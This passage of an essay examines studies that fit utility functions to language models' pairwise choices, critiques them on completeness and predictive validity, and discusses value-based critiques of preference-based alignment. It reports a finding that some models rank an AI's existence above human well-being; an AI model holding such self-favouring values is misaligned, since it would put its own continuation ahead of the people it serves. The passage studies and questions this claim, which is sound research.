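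They then fitted a utility function that leaves room for inconsistent answers. Each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which measures how much its utility fluctuates. If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the probability that the model chooses x over y is

Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

For example, if the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

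Larger models gave answers that fitted utility functions better. In the largest models, preferences formed a cycle in fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that these models have developed their own value systems, including some that rank an AI's existence above human well-being.

The fitted function uses only 1,000 numbers to summarise preferences across the 124,750 possible pairs of 500 outcomes. But it is still a list with a separate entry for each outcome, so the models' preferences can be highly consistent without following any simple principle.

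The method is also a poor test of completeness. A model that doesn't rank two outcomes, even as equal, still has to answer "A" or "B", so it would look indifferent between them. Mazeika and colleagues treat a model's confidence in its answers as a proxy for completeness, but to tell a missing ranking from indifference they would have to improve one outcome slightly and ask again, as in the small-improvement argument.

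The fitted numbers may also describe only how a model answers this type of question. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to seven models, and these predicted 94.4% of choices not used in the fitting. They then had the models write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition. Each prompt said that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The model had ranked that outcome high in one version of the prompt and low in the other. Other language models judged the entries without knowing which version each came from.

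| Comparison | How often judges preferred the first text |
|---|---|
| Highly ranked outcome or low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Urged to do well or not urged | 76.8% |
| Told it is "world-class" or told it is "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Winning funds something harmful or funds nothing | 40.5% |

The result for ranked outcomes was indistinguishable from chance, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable effect. The models could write better, since they did so when the prompt urged them to. An agent that maximised the fitted utilities would have used that ability if it thought a better essay would help fund the outcome it preferred.

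The harmful causes made the writing worse even though they were as imaginary as the sponsor, which a model may not treat as real. But developers had probably trained the models to avoid those causes, so the comparison shows that some outcomes can affect a model's work without showing that its own ranking does. Zhou and Ackerman also cite a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues, in which models' preferences matched their advice about donations but had mixed or no effects on their task performance. As with the students who priced one bet higher but chose the other, one way of asking produces orderly numbers that fail to predict what happens in another setting.

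### Values behind the preferences

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that this approach is wrong to treat preferences as basic, either in describing people or in deciding what we should do for them. It criticises a set of views that it calls *preferentist*, including the views that people approximately maximise the satisfaction of their preferences, which a utility function can represent, and that maximising expected utility is the standard of rational agency.

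Preference reversals support the descriptive part of this criticism. If people work out a preference when asked, using whatever considerations the question brings to mind, their preferences cannot be the starting point for explaining what they value. The normative part depends partly on whether rational people may leave some values unranked.

Knowing the reasons behind people's preferences also helps us predict how they will value new options. Suppose two neighbours both want the local hospital to stop its night flights. One hates the noise, and the other thinks the money would save more lives elsewhere. Their utilities might match for every existing option. If someone then invents a silent helicopter, the first neighbour will drop the objection and the second will not. A complete utility function for each neighbour would already include the silent helicopter, but someone who knew only their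 utilities for existing options could not work out the rest from those utilities and would have to ask the neighbours for their reasons.
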